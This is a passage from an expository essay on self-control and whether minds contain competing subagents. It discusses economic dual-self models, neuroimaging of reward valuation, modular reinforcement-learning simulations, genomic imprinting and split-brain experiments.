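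He also claims that resolve need not take effort. Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath report little urge to smoke that day, though they have strong urges on other days. In *Resolve is always effortful*, Massin and Gauchot (2021) reply that such cases are habits left behind by earlier resolve, and that resolve itself always takes effort. The two sides agree on what these smokers experience and differ mainly over whether to call it resolve.

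Other commentators doubt that willpower matters as much as Ainslie supposes. *Willpower is overrated* cites field studies with very different success rates. In one, people who tried to resist a temptation succeeded less than half the time. *Willpower is a form of, but not synonymous with, self-control* (2021) recommends acting before willpower is needed. Both points suggest that personal rules explain only part of how people control themselves. Bermúdez, in *Willpower needs tactical skill*, objects that Ainslie's theory doesn't explain how people choose the right method for a situation. Two people with equally strong motives might differ because one recognises sooner that she needs a rule.

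A more basic criticism concerns the problem that willpower is supposed to solve. In *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* (2021), Ross thinks that Ainslie gives too much weight to delay, because animals seldom face choices that differ only in timing and people also have to deal with uncertainty. In his *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort* (2021), Ainslie reports that none of the 26 commentators appeared to dispute that people discount hyperbolically, but some thought that other models, including ones that treat delay as risk, could make the same predictions. As Sozou's model showed, someone who discounts for an unknown risk can have a hyperbolic curve and still keep to her plans. She would have no temporary preference to overcome, so she would not need a personal rule.

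## Is there a planner and a doer in the brain?

In Ainslie's theory, a smoker needs no separate faculty of will to restrain herself, because the rewards she expects determine what she does. Other theorists think she can restrain herself only if a patient system in her restrains an impulsive one, and in their models the two operate at the same time. If the brain contains two such systems, they would be better candidates for subagents than Sunday's and Monday's preferences, which exist one after the other.

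### One planner and many doers

Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, thought that Strotz had left out which preference a person regards as right. At three o'clock, a shopper may want fish for dinner but know that by dinner time she will want meat. Knowing that her preference will change doesn't tell her which to buy. She has a reason to commit herself to fish only if she regards her afternoon preference as the right one. A dieter does regard her earlier preference as the right one, so she is in conflict with herself when tempted.

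Shefrin and Thaler represent this conflict by dividing a person who lives for T periods into T doers and one planner. The doer for period t controls that period's consumption, cₜ, and gets satisfaction Zₜ(cₜ) from it. It doesn't care about other periods, but all the doers draw on the same lifetime budget. The planner cares about the whole lifetime and ranks consumption plans by a function V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T).

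The planner is like an employer whose staff have their own interests, so Shefrin and Thaler expected people to control themselves by the methods organisations use. Like Strotz, they cited savings clubs, some of which paid no interest for many years.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) discussed the published version of the model, from 1981, when it awarded Thaler the economics prize. Shefrin (2025) calls the model the first formal economic model with two systems in one decision-maker, and argues that the evidence favours this behavioural approach over a game-theoretic one. But he is defending his own model, and the original claim was only that people behave *as if* they had two sets of preferences.

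### The price of self-control

Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, explicitly modeled the utility lost through restraint. Their model has a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, each of which cares only about its own period. All the selves enjoy the same things. In each period, the long-run self can change what the short-run self prefers before the short-run self acts, but exerting this influence reduces the utility of both.

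Because the short-run self always does what it then prefers, the game reduces to a single maximisation problem. In the simplest version, the person chooses actions a₁, a₂, … to maximise

Σ δᵗ⁻¹ [u(aₜ) − γ(mₜ − u(aₜ))],

where u(aₜ) is the pleasure she gets in period t, mₜ is the most pleasure she could have had in that period, and δ is her discount factor. She pays γ for every unit of immediate pleasure she passes up.

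Suppose she can have 1 unit now or 2 units next period, and δ is 0.9. Taking the 1 unit is worth 1. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 2 − γ, which is 0.8 if γ is 1, so she takes the 1 unit. Now suppose both rewards are one period further off and she chooses today. Neither option offers any pleasure today, so choosing the later one requires no self-control. It is worth 1.62 to her and the sooner one 0.9, so she chooses to wait.

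Her preference reverses as the rewards draw near, as in the β-δ model. For a single choice of this kind, the two models make the same prediction if β = 1/(1 + γ), so the average β of 0.75 for rewards other than money corresponds to a γ of one-third.

The models differ on the value of commitment. If γ is 0.5, waiting is worth 1.3 and she will resist the sooner reward when it arrives. One period earlier, that is worth 0.9 × 1.3, or 1.17. If someone removed the sooner reward in advance, she would get the full 1.62. Commitment is therefore worth 0.45 to her even though she would resist without it, like the dieter who prefers a restaurant without desserts. A person with β-δ preferences who expected to resist would gain nothing from commitment.

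Models in which short-run selves care only about the present are too simple, because they imply that impatience drops once, after the first period, and then stays constant. *Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) cites data from Myerson and Green in which impatience declined gradually. The interest rate implied by people's valuations of a hypothetical $1,000 fell from 132% over the first week to 26% in the second and third years and 6.6% after the tenth.

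Fudenberg and Levine therefore gave the short-run selves some concern for the future, though less than the long-run self has. The revised model can also explain why people are more patient when they settle a series of choices at once, since the later temptations hardly attract the present short-run self. But Fudenberg and Levine concede that its basic version can't explain why students also became more patient when researchers merely suggested that one choice would predict the rest. Ainslie's theory does imply this effect.

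### One agent with preferences over menus

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, represent the same struggle without a second self. Their example is a woman who decides in the morning where to have lunch. She thinks a vegetarian meal would be better for her, but knows that she will crave a hamburger if there is one on the menu. Gul and Pesendorfer give her preferences over menus as well as meals. A menu A is worth

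U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the meals on the menu. The function u ranks meals when there is no alternative to them, and v measures how tempting they are.

Suppose u is 10 for the vegetarian meal and 4 for the hamburger, while v is 0 for the vegetarian meal and 3 for the hamburger. A restaurant that serves only the vegetarian meal is worth 10 to her, and one that serves only hamburgers is worth 4. If a restaurant serves both, she compares 10 + 0 with 4 + 3 and eats the vegetarian meal, but the temptation subtracts 3, so this menu is worth 7. If the hamburger's v were 8, she would eat it, and the menu with both would be worth 4, the same as hamburgers alone.

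This woman breaks the rule that deleting an option can't make a person better off, but her preferences don't change between morning and lunch. She has one utility function, which assigns numbers to menus as well as meals. This resembles other rescues by redescription, since it treats "a vegetarian meal while a hamburger was available" as a new outcome, but Gul and Pesendorfer limit what the new descriptions can do. Their main axiom, Set Betweenness, requires that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she ranks the combined menu no higher than A and no lower than B. People can violate this, so the theory could turn out to be false.

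The formula is also closely related to Fudenberg and Levine's. If u is the total long-run value of an option and v is γ times its immediate pleasure, the linear version of their model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms. Choices between menus then can't reveal the number of selves, which is a matter of interpretation. Fudenberg and Levine accept that their model could equally describe a single self whose behaviour depends on two subsystems.

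### Which observations would separate the accounts?

Some observations can at least distinguish models in which resisting temptation is itself unpleasant from models of ordinary present bias. In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) looked for people who want a temptation removed even though they expect to resist it. She had 120 people watch a four-digit number that changed every second and paid them $2 for each correct answer to five prompts. They could give up the payment for one prompt to read a strange personal story by someone else in the room. Before starting, they ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a free choice during the task.

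In the initial rankings, 36% put no access first, free choice second and certain access last. The figure was 23% on a stricter count based on how much money they would pay or how much extra work they would do. Nearly all of them predicted that they would resist. Toussaert assigned the arrangements partly at random, so some of them were given free choice anyway. Only one of these read the story, compared with more than 20% of the other participants who had free choice. Only 2.5% gave the ranking expected of a person with present bias who knows that she will give in, which puts no access first and treats free choice as no better than certain access.

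*Information and Temptation* (2023) reports a similar pattern with information that people would rather not have. Almost half of the participants were tempted by it, but few of those made inconsistent choices, and the others exercised self-control but found it burdensome. Toussaert's data fit Set Betweenness less well. About a third of her participants violated the axiom by ranking free choice strictly above both other arrangements, perhaps because they were unsure what they would want.

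In the version of the dual-self model that Fudenberg and Levine prefer, self-control becomes harder the more of it a person needs, so adding a third option can change her choice between the first two. Suppose broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream have overall values of 10, 8 and 0, and immediate pleasures of 0, 1 and 3. Resisting the most tempting option available lowers the chosen option's value by the square of the immediate pleasure forgone. A diner offered only broccoli and yogurt picks broccoli, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 8. When ice cream is also available, broccoli falls to 10 − 9 = 1 and yogurt to 8 − 4 = 4, so she picks yogurt. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the ice cream would make her lunch less pleasant but could never change her choice between broccoli and yogurt.

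Fudenberg and Levine cite an experiment by Shiv and Fedorikhin as evidence that self-control draws on a limited capacity. Participants memorised a number and then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. With real desserts in front of them, 63% of those who had to remember seven digits chose cake, compared with 41% of those who had to remember two. With photographs, the figures were 45% and 42%. Fudenberg and Levine also cite research in which one act of self-control seemed to weaken the next, but a 2016 replication by Hagger and colleagues, with more than 2,000 participants in 23 laboratories, found almost no effect.

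None of these observations shows how many selves a person has. Resisting a hamburger could be unpleasant because two systems are in conflict or because one agent dislikes looking at food she has decided not to eat. We need evidence about the mechanism to tell these explanations apart.

### Separate systems for now and later?

In *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (2004), McClure, Laibson and colleagues seemed to have found the two systems. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Brain regions battle decision making dominance*, they scanned 14 volunteers who chose between gift certificates worth $5 to $40. The volunteers could get larger amounts by waiting, typically for two to six weeks. Parts of the limbic system connected with the chemical messenger dopamine were more active when one option was immediate. The lateral prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex,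 which are associated with planning and abstract thought, were equally active at all delays. When volunteers chose the later reward, these areas were relatively more active.

The researchers identified the limbic areas with β and the others with δ. In *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (2007), McClure, Ericson and colleagues found the same contrast in the juice experiment with thirsty participants. The contrast disappeared when they postponed every drink by ten minutes.

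But people value immediate rewards more, so an area that tracked the value of *all* rewards would also be more active when one of them was immediate. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this possibility in 2007 by scanning ten people as they repeatedly chose between $20 immediately and a larger sum six hours to 180 days later. The immediate offer never changed, so any change in activity from one trial to the next had to come from the delayed one. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how steeply they discounted delayed rewards, and so what each delayed sum was worth to them.

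Activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex followed this subjective value at every delay, and fell more steeply with delay in more impatient people. These were largely the areas that McClure and colleagues had linked to immediate rewards. If they had responded only to immediacy, their activity should have fallen much faster with delay than each person's valuations did.

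In a further study in 2010, Kable and Glimcher found that activity in these areas didn't depend on whether an immediate reward was available. This is hard to reconcile with a separate system for immediate rewards, at least for money. The samples of 14 and ten are very small, but a common value signal has wider support. Bartra, McGuire and Kable combined 206 imaging studies in 2013 and found that activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked subjective value for money and for other rewards.

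Different processes could influence a common value signal. In 2009, Hare, Camerer and Rangel scanned 37 dieters as they chose foods. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much all the dieters wanted the food. This activity reflected both health and taste in dieters who controlled themselves well, but only taste in the others. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when people refused tasty but unhealthy food, and it appeared to change the value signal. In 2010, Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards more often, although they rated the rewards as no more or less attractive than before. So the lateral prefrontal cortex contributes to patience, but it may do so partly after the brain has valued the options.

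### Looking ahead and relying on habit

A different division concerns how the brain calculates value. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that it uses two methods. In model-based control, an animal relies on knowledge of what each action leads to, and works out how good the result would be now. In model-free control, it relies on a stored value Q for each action, which it adjusts after every outcome:

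new Q = old Q + α(r − old Q),

where r is the reward it received and α is the speed of learning. If Q is 10 and α is 0.1, one unrewarded attempt lowers Q only to 9. The stored value is quick to use but slow to reflect a change. On their proposal, the method whose estimate is less uncertain controls the action. Looking ahead should therefore dominate early in training, and stored values later.

The key experiments predate the theory. Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets repellent by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. He then tested the rats with a lever that no longer delivered pellets, so that pressing couldn't teach them anything new about the taste. Rats that had earned 100 pellets in training pressed less than untreated rats, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the pellets.

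Killcross and Coutureau showed in 2003 that the two kinds of control depend on different brain areas. When they damaged one part of the rats' medial prefrontal cortex, even moderately trained animals pressed out of habit. After damage to a neighbouring part, heavily trained animals still adjusted to the change in the food.

This resembles the way a long-time smoker lights a cigarette without thinking, but five experiments reported by de Wit and colleagues in 2018 failed to produce such habits in people through extended training. The outputs of the two methods also don't seem to be separate everywhere in the human brain. When Daw and colleagues scanned 17 people in 2011, activity in the ventral striatum reflected both stored values and looking ahead, in proportions that matched those in each person's choices.

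Habits may not involve values at all. In 2025, Greenstreet and colleagues reported that dopamine activity in one part of the mouse striatum strengthens repeated actions, whether or not they were rewarding. A habit formed this way would not be directed at a goal, so it is even less like a short-sighted doer who wants pleasure now.

### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge distinguishes "liking", the pleasure of a reward, from "wanting", the motivational pull of the reward or of cues for it. The planner-doer model combines the two in the doer's satisfaction. Berridge measures liking in rats by their facial reactions, since they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do.

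Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains. The animals stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips normally when they tasted sugar. Mice with unusually high dopamine ran more directly to a sweet reward, but their faces gave no sign that they enjoyed it more.

In a 2013 experiment, Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of extremely salty water into the mouth, and the rats learned to back away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt, a state they had never been in. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it, before they had tasted the salt in their new state. A value stored from past experience would have kept them away, so their bodily state must have directly changed how attractive the lever was.

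If people are similar, a smoker can crave cigarettes she no longer enjoys, and her craving can grow without any change in what she expects from smoking. This makes akrasia easier to understand, because a desire can strengthen or weaken without a change in pleasure or judgement. It also makes it harder to defend the idea that the doer is a small agent that maximises its own pleasure.

### One agent or two?

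A common value signal doesn't by itself rule out separate agents in the brain, since a parliament also produces a single tally of votes from members who are separate agents. Brain scans are also too coarse to show whether an area that looks uniform contains groups of cells carrying different values, because one point in an image covers hundreds of thousands of nerve cells. Whether the brain contains separate agents depends on whether the processes behind the signal have their own goals and information and use them to select actions.

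The heavily trained rat comes closest to having a separate planner and doer. It refuses to eat the pellets, so something in its brain registers that they are now repellent, yet it keeps pressing the lever as if they were still good. One process lacks information that another has, which was not true in any of the earlier cases of conflict. But in Daw, Niv and Dayan's theory, both methods estimate future reward, and the stored value is merely out of date. The two methods can therefore produce different estimates without serving different goals.

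The planner and the doer have different goals, but the evidence that they are separate systems in the brain is weak. Liking and wanting can occur separately, but liking alone doesn't select actions, and wanting seems to be a drive whose strength varies with bodily state and cues. Present evidence fits one agent with several valuation processes, which use different information and can be inconsistent, better than it fits two agents. The dual-self model is still useful for calculating self-control costs, and results from Toussaert's participants suggest that those costs are real, but a person can incur them without having a second self to restrain.

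## Why would a brain be built from competing drives?

A brain with several valuation processes still controls only one body. An animal that is hungry, thirsty and frightened can't eat, drink and run away at once, and choosing among such actions is called the action-selection problem. In its simplest version, the two-resource problem, an agent has two needs that compete for its time. For example, the simulated agents in *The Long-Term Efficacy of “Social Buffering” in Artificial Social Agents* must maintain both their energy and their social contact.

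A utility function would let an animal compare food, water and safety on one scale, but no such scale is given in advance. How much danger the animal should accept for a drink depends on how thirsty it is, how close the predator is and whether there will be water tomorrow. *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* (2019) points out that trading needs against one another in a complex natural environment takes a lot of computation. A brain might instead use separate drives and a rough way of resolving conflicts between them.

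### Approach and avoidance

In the 1940s the psychologist Neal Miller worked out what happens when the same place both attracts and repels an animal. He assumed that the tendencies to approach and to avoid both grow as the animal gets nearer, that avoidance grows more steeply, and that the animal follows the stronger one. Greater hunger strengthens the tendency to approach at every distance, and greater fear does the same for the tendency to avoid.

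Suppose that at a distance of d centimetres a rat's tendency to approach is 50 − d and its tendency to avoid is 80 − 4d. At 15 cm the tendencies are 35 and 20, so it moves forward. At 5 cm they are 45 and 60, so it backs away. It should end up hesitating at 10 cm, where both are 40. If hunger adds 15 to its approach tendency, it should get as close as 5 cm.

Judson Brown, who worked with Miller, measured the two slopes separately by putting rats in harnesses and recording how hard they pulled at different points in an alley. Rats that had received shocks at the far end pulled away hard when they were close to it and barely pulled at a distance. Hungry rats that had found food there pulled towards it only somewhat harder when they were close. Other rats, which had received both food and shocks in the same place, typically ran part of the way and stopped. They went further when they were hungrier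 and stopped earlier after stronger shocks.

Miller thought fear fades faster with distance than hunger does because fear depends on the sight and smell of the place, whereas a rat is hungry wherever it goes. His model produces long hesitation from just two drives and a comparison of their strength.

### Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, divided the mind into many more parts in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He called these parts "agents" and described each as doing something so simple that it takes no thought. Groups of agents form agencies, which can do more complicated things.

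In Minsky's main example, a child is playing with blocks. An agency called Builder makes towers by switching on simpler agents that find, grasp and place blocks, and a rival called Wrecker knocks the towers down. Both belong to a larger agency for playing with blocks, which competes with the agencies that handle eating and sleeping. Minsky suggested that the longer an agency's subordinates stay in conflict, the weaker that agency becomes against its own rivals. If Builder and Wrecker deadlock, the child stops playing and goes to eat, without any judge having to choose between building and wrecking.

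Minsky also thought that one agency could exploit another. Once, when he was growing sleepy over a problem, he imagined that a competitor was about to solve it, and his anger kept him working. The competitor had never shown any interest in that kind of problem. Minsky controlled himself here without a fine or a personal rule. But he was proposing how a mind could work, and an anecdote can't show that ours works this way.

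Neither account explains why natural selection would tolerate conflict, which has disadvantages. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* describes simulations of simple agents that each maximise their own utility within a network of constraints. Their conflicting interests generally prevent them from finding the arrangement with the highest total utility.

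### Conflict as a result of limited computation

One answer is that a brain without conflict would require too many resources. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed decision-making systems that have a single purpose but face the kind of limits that physiology imposes on a brain. They proved that the best system within such limits can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another. This conflict arises even though the parts don't reproduce separately and selection acts only on the whole.

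A simple count suggests why limits matter, though it is not the paper's proof. Suppose an animal has ten needs, each of which can be at ten levels. A complete rule would list the best action for every combination, which takes 10¹⁰ entries. Ten systems that each respond to one need take only 100 entries, plus some way of settling disagreements. Any one of these systems would be disastrous in sole control, since the hunger system would have the animal eat in front of a predator, but together they may still be the best brain the animal can have within its limits.

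The theorem shows that conflict *can* be optimal, but not whether it is optimal in people. Livnat and Pippenger added in *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems* (2008) that, for almost all behavioural tasks and a wide range of limits, the best possible decision-making networks make systematic mistakes. A smoker's inconsistent choices therefore don't necessarily mean that evolution produced a badly designed brain. But a single system with limited capacity can also make systematic mistakes, so this result doesn't particularly support the idea that the brain has competing parts.

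Limited information may also help explain competing drives. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why evolution would make people's utility depend on tempting options they don't choose, like the hamburger on the lunch menu. A creature that knew exactly how each action affected its reproduction would need no goal except reproduction. People don't know this, so direct desires for food or sex can serve them better on average, even when those desires upset a sensible plan.

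Selection can also favour varied choices when a whole population faces the same risk. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model copies of an artificial agent that can either pursue a task or observe a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations only the copies that pursue the task reproduce, and in the other 20% only those that observe the rule. If every copy always pursues the task, the lineage dies out the first time the rule matters. It grows fastest when 80% of copies pursue the task, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). This explains why agents might not all put the same objective first, but it doesn't show that they need competing drives, because an agent that chose at random would do just as well as one with two competing parts.

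### A learner for each need

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on programs that learn from reward by trial and error. Each program moved around a grid with four resources concentrated in different places. It had an internal level for each resource, which started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 with every step. The aim was to keep all four levels at 5 over a single run of 30,000 steps.

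The researchers compared a single neural network with a modular learner that had a separate network for each need. They gave both learners about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total. The single network received a reward whenever its combined drive fell. If hᵢ is the level of resource i, that drive is

D = √[(5 − h₁)⁴ + (5 − h₂)⁴ + (5 − h₃)⁴ + (5 − h₄)⁴].

Each module received a reward only for reducing its own drive, (5 − hᵢ)².

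The program added up its modules' ratings for each move and chose the move with the highest total. Suppose the food module rates north at 5, east at 4 and south at 1, while the water module rates them at 1, 4 and 5. The totals are 6, 8 and 6, so the program goes east, even though neither module rated east highest.

Learners of this kind usually have to make many random moves at first, or they settle on a poor strategy too early. The single network did better when the researchers phased out its random moves more gradually, over up to 10,000 steps. The modular learner did at least as well as the best single networks even when its random moves fell to 1% almost immediately. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that having several modules makes the program explore more, because when it goes to find water, the food module learns about places the program would not have visited for food.

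The researchers also fixed one internal level at 20 halfway through the run, far above any level the programs had encountered. The modular learner kept the other three levels steady, but the single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

The researchers used the discount factor that suited the single network best, so that choice didn't put it at a disadvantage. But the two learners differed in their rewards as well as their structure, which could explain some of the modular learner's advantage. Suppose one level is 4 below target, another is 1 below and the rest are on target. Meeting the smaller need lowers the combined drive only from 16.03 to 16, so the single network gets a reward of 0.03, while the module for that need gets a reward of 1.

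The follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that modular learners also did better when the environment changed and when the number of needs grew. One learner may be enough when there are only a few needs. For example, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes a single agent that learned to solve a two-resource problem.

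These simulations give a good reason for a brain to learn about each need separately. They give less reason to think that it chooses between actions without a common scale of value, because the modular learner adds up its ratings of each action on one scale and takes the action with the highest total.

### Genes from two parents

The evolutionary biologist David Haig traces some inner conflict to a different source, imprinted genes. Most genes work the same way whichever parent they came from, but in a small number, the imprinted ones, the copy from one parent is partly or wholly silent. Selection can therefore act differently on genes that are active when inherited from the father and those that are active when inherited from the mother.

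A gene that a child inherited from its mother has a one-half chance of also being in her next child. For a gene from the father, the chance is p/2, where p is the probability that the next child has the same father. Suppose p is one-half, and extra milk benefits the child by 3 units but harms the next child by 8. For the maternal gene, the harm counts as 4, which is more than the benefit, so selection favours taking less milk. For the paternal gene, the harm counts as only 2, so selection favours taking more.

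Haig found support in two disorders that involve the same region of chromosome 15. Children with Prader–Willi syndrome lack working paternal copies of several genes there. As babies they suck weakly and sleep a lot, and later they develop an insatiable appetite. Children with Angelman syndrome lack a working maternal copy of another gene in the region, and they tend to wake often. The weak sucking fits the theory well, since paternal genes should encourage a baby to demand milk. Night waking fits too, because frequent suckling can delay the mother's next pregnancy. The later appetite is harder to explain. Haig and Robert Wharton proposed that maternal genes favour an early interest in foods other than milk, which spares the mother, but they fitted this explanation to a symptom doctors already knew about.

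The disorders show what happens when a gene's contribution is missing, not how two sets of genes compete in a healthy person. Spurrett, in *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*, notes that imprinted genes affect body size and brain size. Conflict of that kind can end during development, and opposed genes could likewise produce a single appetite of middling strength rather than two competing ones. The theory also concerns what harms or benefits relatives, so it does little to explain why a smoker fights her craving.

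### Sotala's subagents

Kaj Sotala combined several of these ideas in *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a series of essays that he began publishing on the forum LessWrong in 2019. He drew on global workspace theory from neuroscience, which holds that many unconscious processes work in parallel and compete to make their contents conscious and so available to the rest of the brain. Sotala treats these processes as subagents that make bids. In his model, one process might predict that a cigarette will bring relief and another that it will bring illness, and the smoker acts on the stronger bid. She is akratic when another bid is stronger than the judgement she would put into words.

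He drew on Internal Family Systems, a psychotherapy that treats a client's mind as a set of parts. To show how such parts could arise without anything mysterious, he imagined designing a robot that has to avoid repeating a catastrophe. The robot stores a memory of the event. One routine steers it away from anything similar, and another takes emergency action if the memory is triggered anyway. The therapy calls the corresponding parts exiles, managers and firefighters. Decades after being humiliated at school, someone might still avoid speaking in public (a manager) and drink heavily after criticism (a firefighter), even though the original danger has passed.

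*Compromising with Compulsion* suggests that time pressure could produce similar divisions. In a fight or a social contest, it helps to recognise the type of situation quickly and switch to a ready-made way of perceiving and acting. Strategies for different situations can contradict each other, so a person may seem like a different agent in each.

Sotala uses "subagent" loosely enough to include competing habits within one learning system. He also acknowledges that he doesn't know how to test whether a mind contains separate subagents or runs one kind of process on contradictory beliefs and goals.

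### When does a part count as an agent?

Edge's *Ceaseless Reinvention Leads To Overlapping Solutions*, an essay by the neuroscientist David Eagleman, calls the brain a "representative democracy" whose parties all believe they know the right way to solve the problem, but a drive such as hunger has no beliefs. We could also describe a thermostat as a truce between a part that wants heat and a part that wants cold, but this would add nothing to what we can predict from the temperature and the setting. Critics of subagent models think most talk of inner parties is equally unhelpful for prediction. A person who is both hungry and tired has two drives, but those drives don't make agreements, such as putting off eating tonight in return for a larger breakfast.

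Dividing a mind into modules can improve predictions of behaviour. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* describes a model of people who had to follow a path, collect targets and avoid obstacles. Each job had its own module, with a reward and discount factor estimated from people's movements. Across the different task instructions, this model matched human behaviour more closely than the alternatives. However, the non-modular alternative also had to use a fixed discount factor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the modules. Each module also has only two parameters, which makes it far simpler than an agent with beliefs and plans.

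*The Algorithmic Agent Perspective and Computational Neuropsychiatry* counts a system as an agent only if it has an objective, builds models of the world, plans, and acts to maximise its objective. A subagent can be simpler. It is a part of the mind that selects actions using its own goals and information. It should still find a new route to its goal when we block the usual one, and keep pursuing the same goal if it gains sole control of the body. To bargain, it would also have to adjust its behaviour to what other parts are likely to do.

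Miller's approach tendency fails the first test, because it only pulls the rat towards a place. A module in the simulations by Dulberg and colleagues can reasonably be called a minimal subagent. It has its own reward and its own learned ratings, and could steer the program by itself, although it receives the same sensory input as the other modules and doesn't bargain with them. Nobody has shown that human hunger or fear has its own learner in this sense. To show it, researchers would need to find a part of the brain that keeps pursuing one need by new means, using information that the rest of the brain doesn't have.

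## Do split-brain patients contain two agents?

The two hemispheres of the brain normally share information through the corpus callosum, a bundle of a few hundred million nerve fibres that is the main connection between them. When drugs fail to control severe epilepsy, a surgeon may cut these fibres to stop seizures from spreading, an operation called a callosotomy. Each hemisphere can then receive information that the other does not, which offers an unusual chance to look for subagents.

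Split-brain patients seem remarkably normal after the operation. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*, they talk and move as before, keep the same IQ and report no obvious change in how they perceive the world. If the operation left two agents with different goals in one body, we might expect the patients' families to notice. But de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, point out that nobody has systematically observed the patients' everyday behaviour in much detail.

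### The classic experiments

Each hemisphere deals mainly with the opposite side of the body and of the visual field. If a person looks at a dot, anything to the left of it reaches the right hemisphere first, and anything to the right reaches the left hemisphere first. The right hemisphere also receives touch signals from the left hand and controls that hand's fine movements. In most people, only the left hemisphere controls speech.

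In the 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga used this crossed wiring to send information to one hemisphere at a time. When they briefly showed a patient something to the left of the dot, he typically said he had seen nothing, yet his left hand could pick out the matching object. Touch gives similar results. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports an example from the psychologist Michael Miller, in which a patient with closed eyes cannot name a comb in her left hand but combs her hair if someone tells her to use the object.

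Patients often explain such actions confidently but incorrectly. *Creative brains* describes a patient whose right hemisphere received a picture of a snowy scene while his left received a picture of a chicken claw. He then pointed to related pictures, a shovel with his left hand and a chicken with his right. Asked about the shovel, he said it was for cleaning out the chicken coop. Gazzaniga attributes such explanations to a "left hemisphere interpreter", a process that makes sense of whatever information is available.

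Bekir, Hopf and colleagues describe a more recent case in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025). A patient they call TJ could not arrange coloured blocks into a simple square with her right hand, and said something was wrong with her vision. She quickly copied five of six patterns with her left hand.

### Patient P.S.

These experiments show that information can be divided, but not that motives can. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued that a split brain is not a split mind unless each half has its own way of valuing events and setting goals. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, tried to meet this standard with a boy known as P.S., who had a callosotomy in January 1976. His right hemisphere could not produce speech, but it understood far more language than any earlier patient's had, and he could use it to spell answers with Scrabble letters.

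The researchers asked P.S. questions aloud with the key words missing, then showed those words only to his right hemisphere. For example, they asked, "If you had your choice, what blank would you pick?" and showed him the word "job". P.S. could not say what the word was. He spelled "automobile race", mainly with his left hand. But he had often said he would be a draftsman, and he said so again when the researchers asked him aloud shortly afterwards.

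P.S. also rated words that the researchers showed to one hemisphere at a time. In the first test he rated 16 words from 1 (good) to 7 (bad), and he consistently rated words as worse when they were shown to his right hemisphere. About a month later he rated 16 words of personal importance on a five-point scale of liking. This time his left- and right-hemisphere ratings were identical for 12 words, one point apart for three, and three points apart for "dope".

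The first test is fairly weak evidence of separate values. Two agents with different tastes should each like some things more than the other does. A uniform shift towards "bad" could instead come from a low mood, as LeDoux and colleagues suggest, or from using the scale differently. The boy's two ambitions are more specific evidence, but one person can like both cars and drafting, and his two ratings of drafting in the second test differed by only one point.

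P.S. was calm on a day when his two hemispheres' ratings of words agreed and difficult to manage on a day when they disagreed. LeDoux and colleagues suspected that conflict between the hemispheres made him anxious. With so few days to compare, it is equally possible that he was already upset and that this made the ratings differ. The researchers also stressed that his case shows what a right hemisphere can contain, not what one normally contains.

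Even so, P.S. comes closer to having two subagents than anyone in the earlier experiments. His right hemisphere had information that his left lacked, and he could use that information to choose an answer about his own future. But spelling the name of a job doesn't show that he was pursuing it. To show that his right hemisphere had a lasting goal of its own, researchers would have needed to see him use his left hand to work towards racing, and find another way when they blocked the first.

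The two hemispheres can also judge the same act differently because their abilities differ. Most adults judge an act more by its intention than by its outcome. But *Moral judgement by the disconnected left and right cerebral hemispheres* (Steckler, Hamlin and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier studies in which split-brain patients who judged written stories with their left hemispheres relied on outcomes. Reasoning about other people's intentions may depend on an area in the right hemisphere, so these patients may have lacked a skill rather than held different values.

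### One hand against the other

Some reports of conflict describe patients whose hands work against each other. The neurologist Victor Mark filmed a woman as he asked how many seizures she had had since her operation. According to The MIT Press Reader, she held up two fingers of her right hand, and her left hand reached over and forced them down. After several more attempts, she held up three fingers on one hand and one on the other. This was a disagreement about a fact. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes what looks more like a conflict of motives, in which a patient knows what she wants to wear, but one hand reaches for something else.

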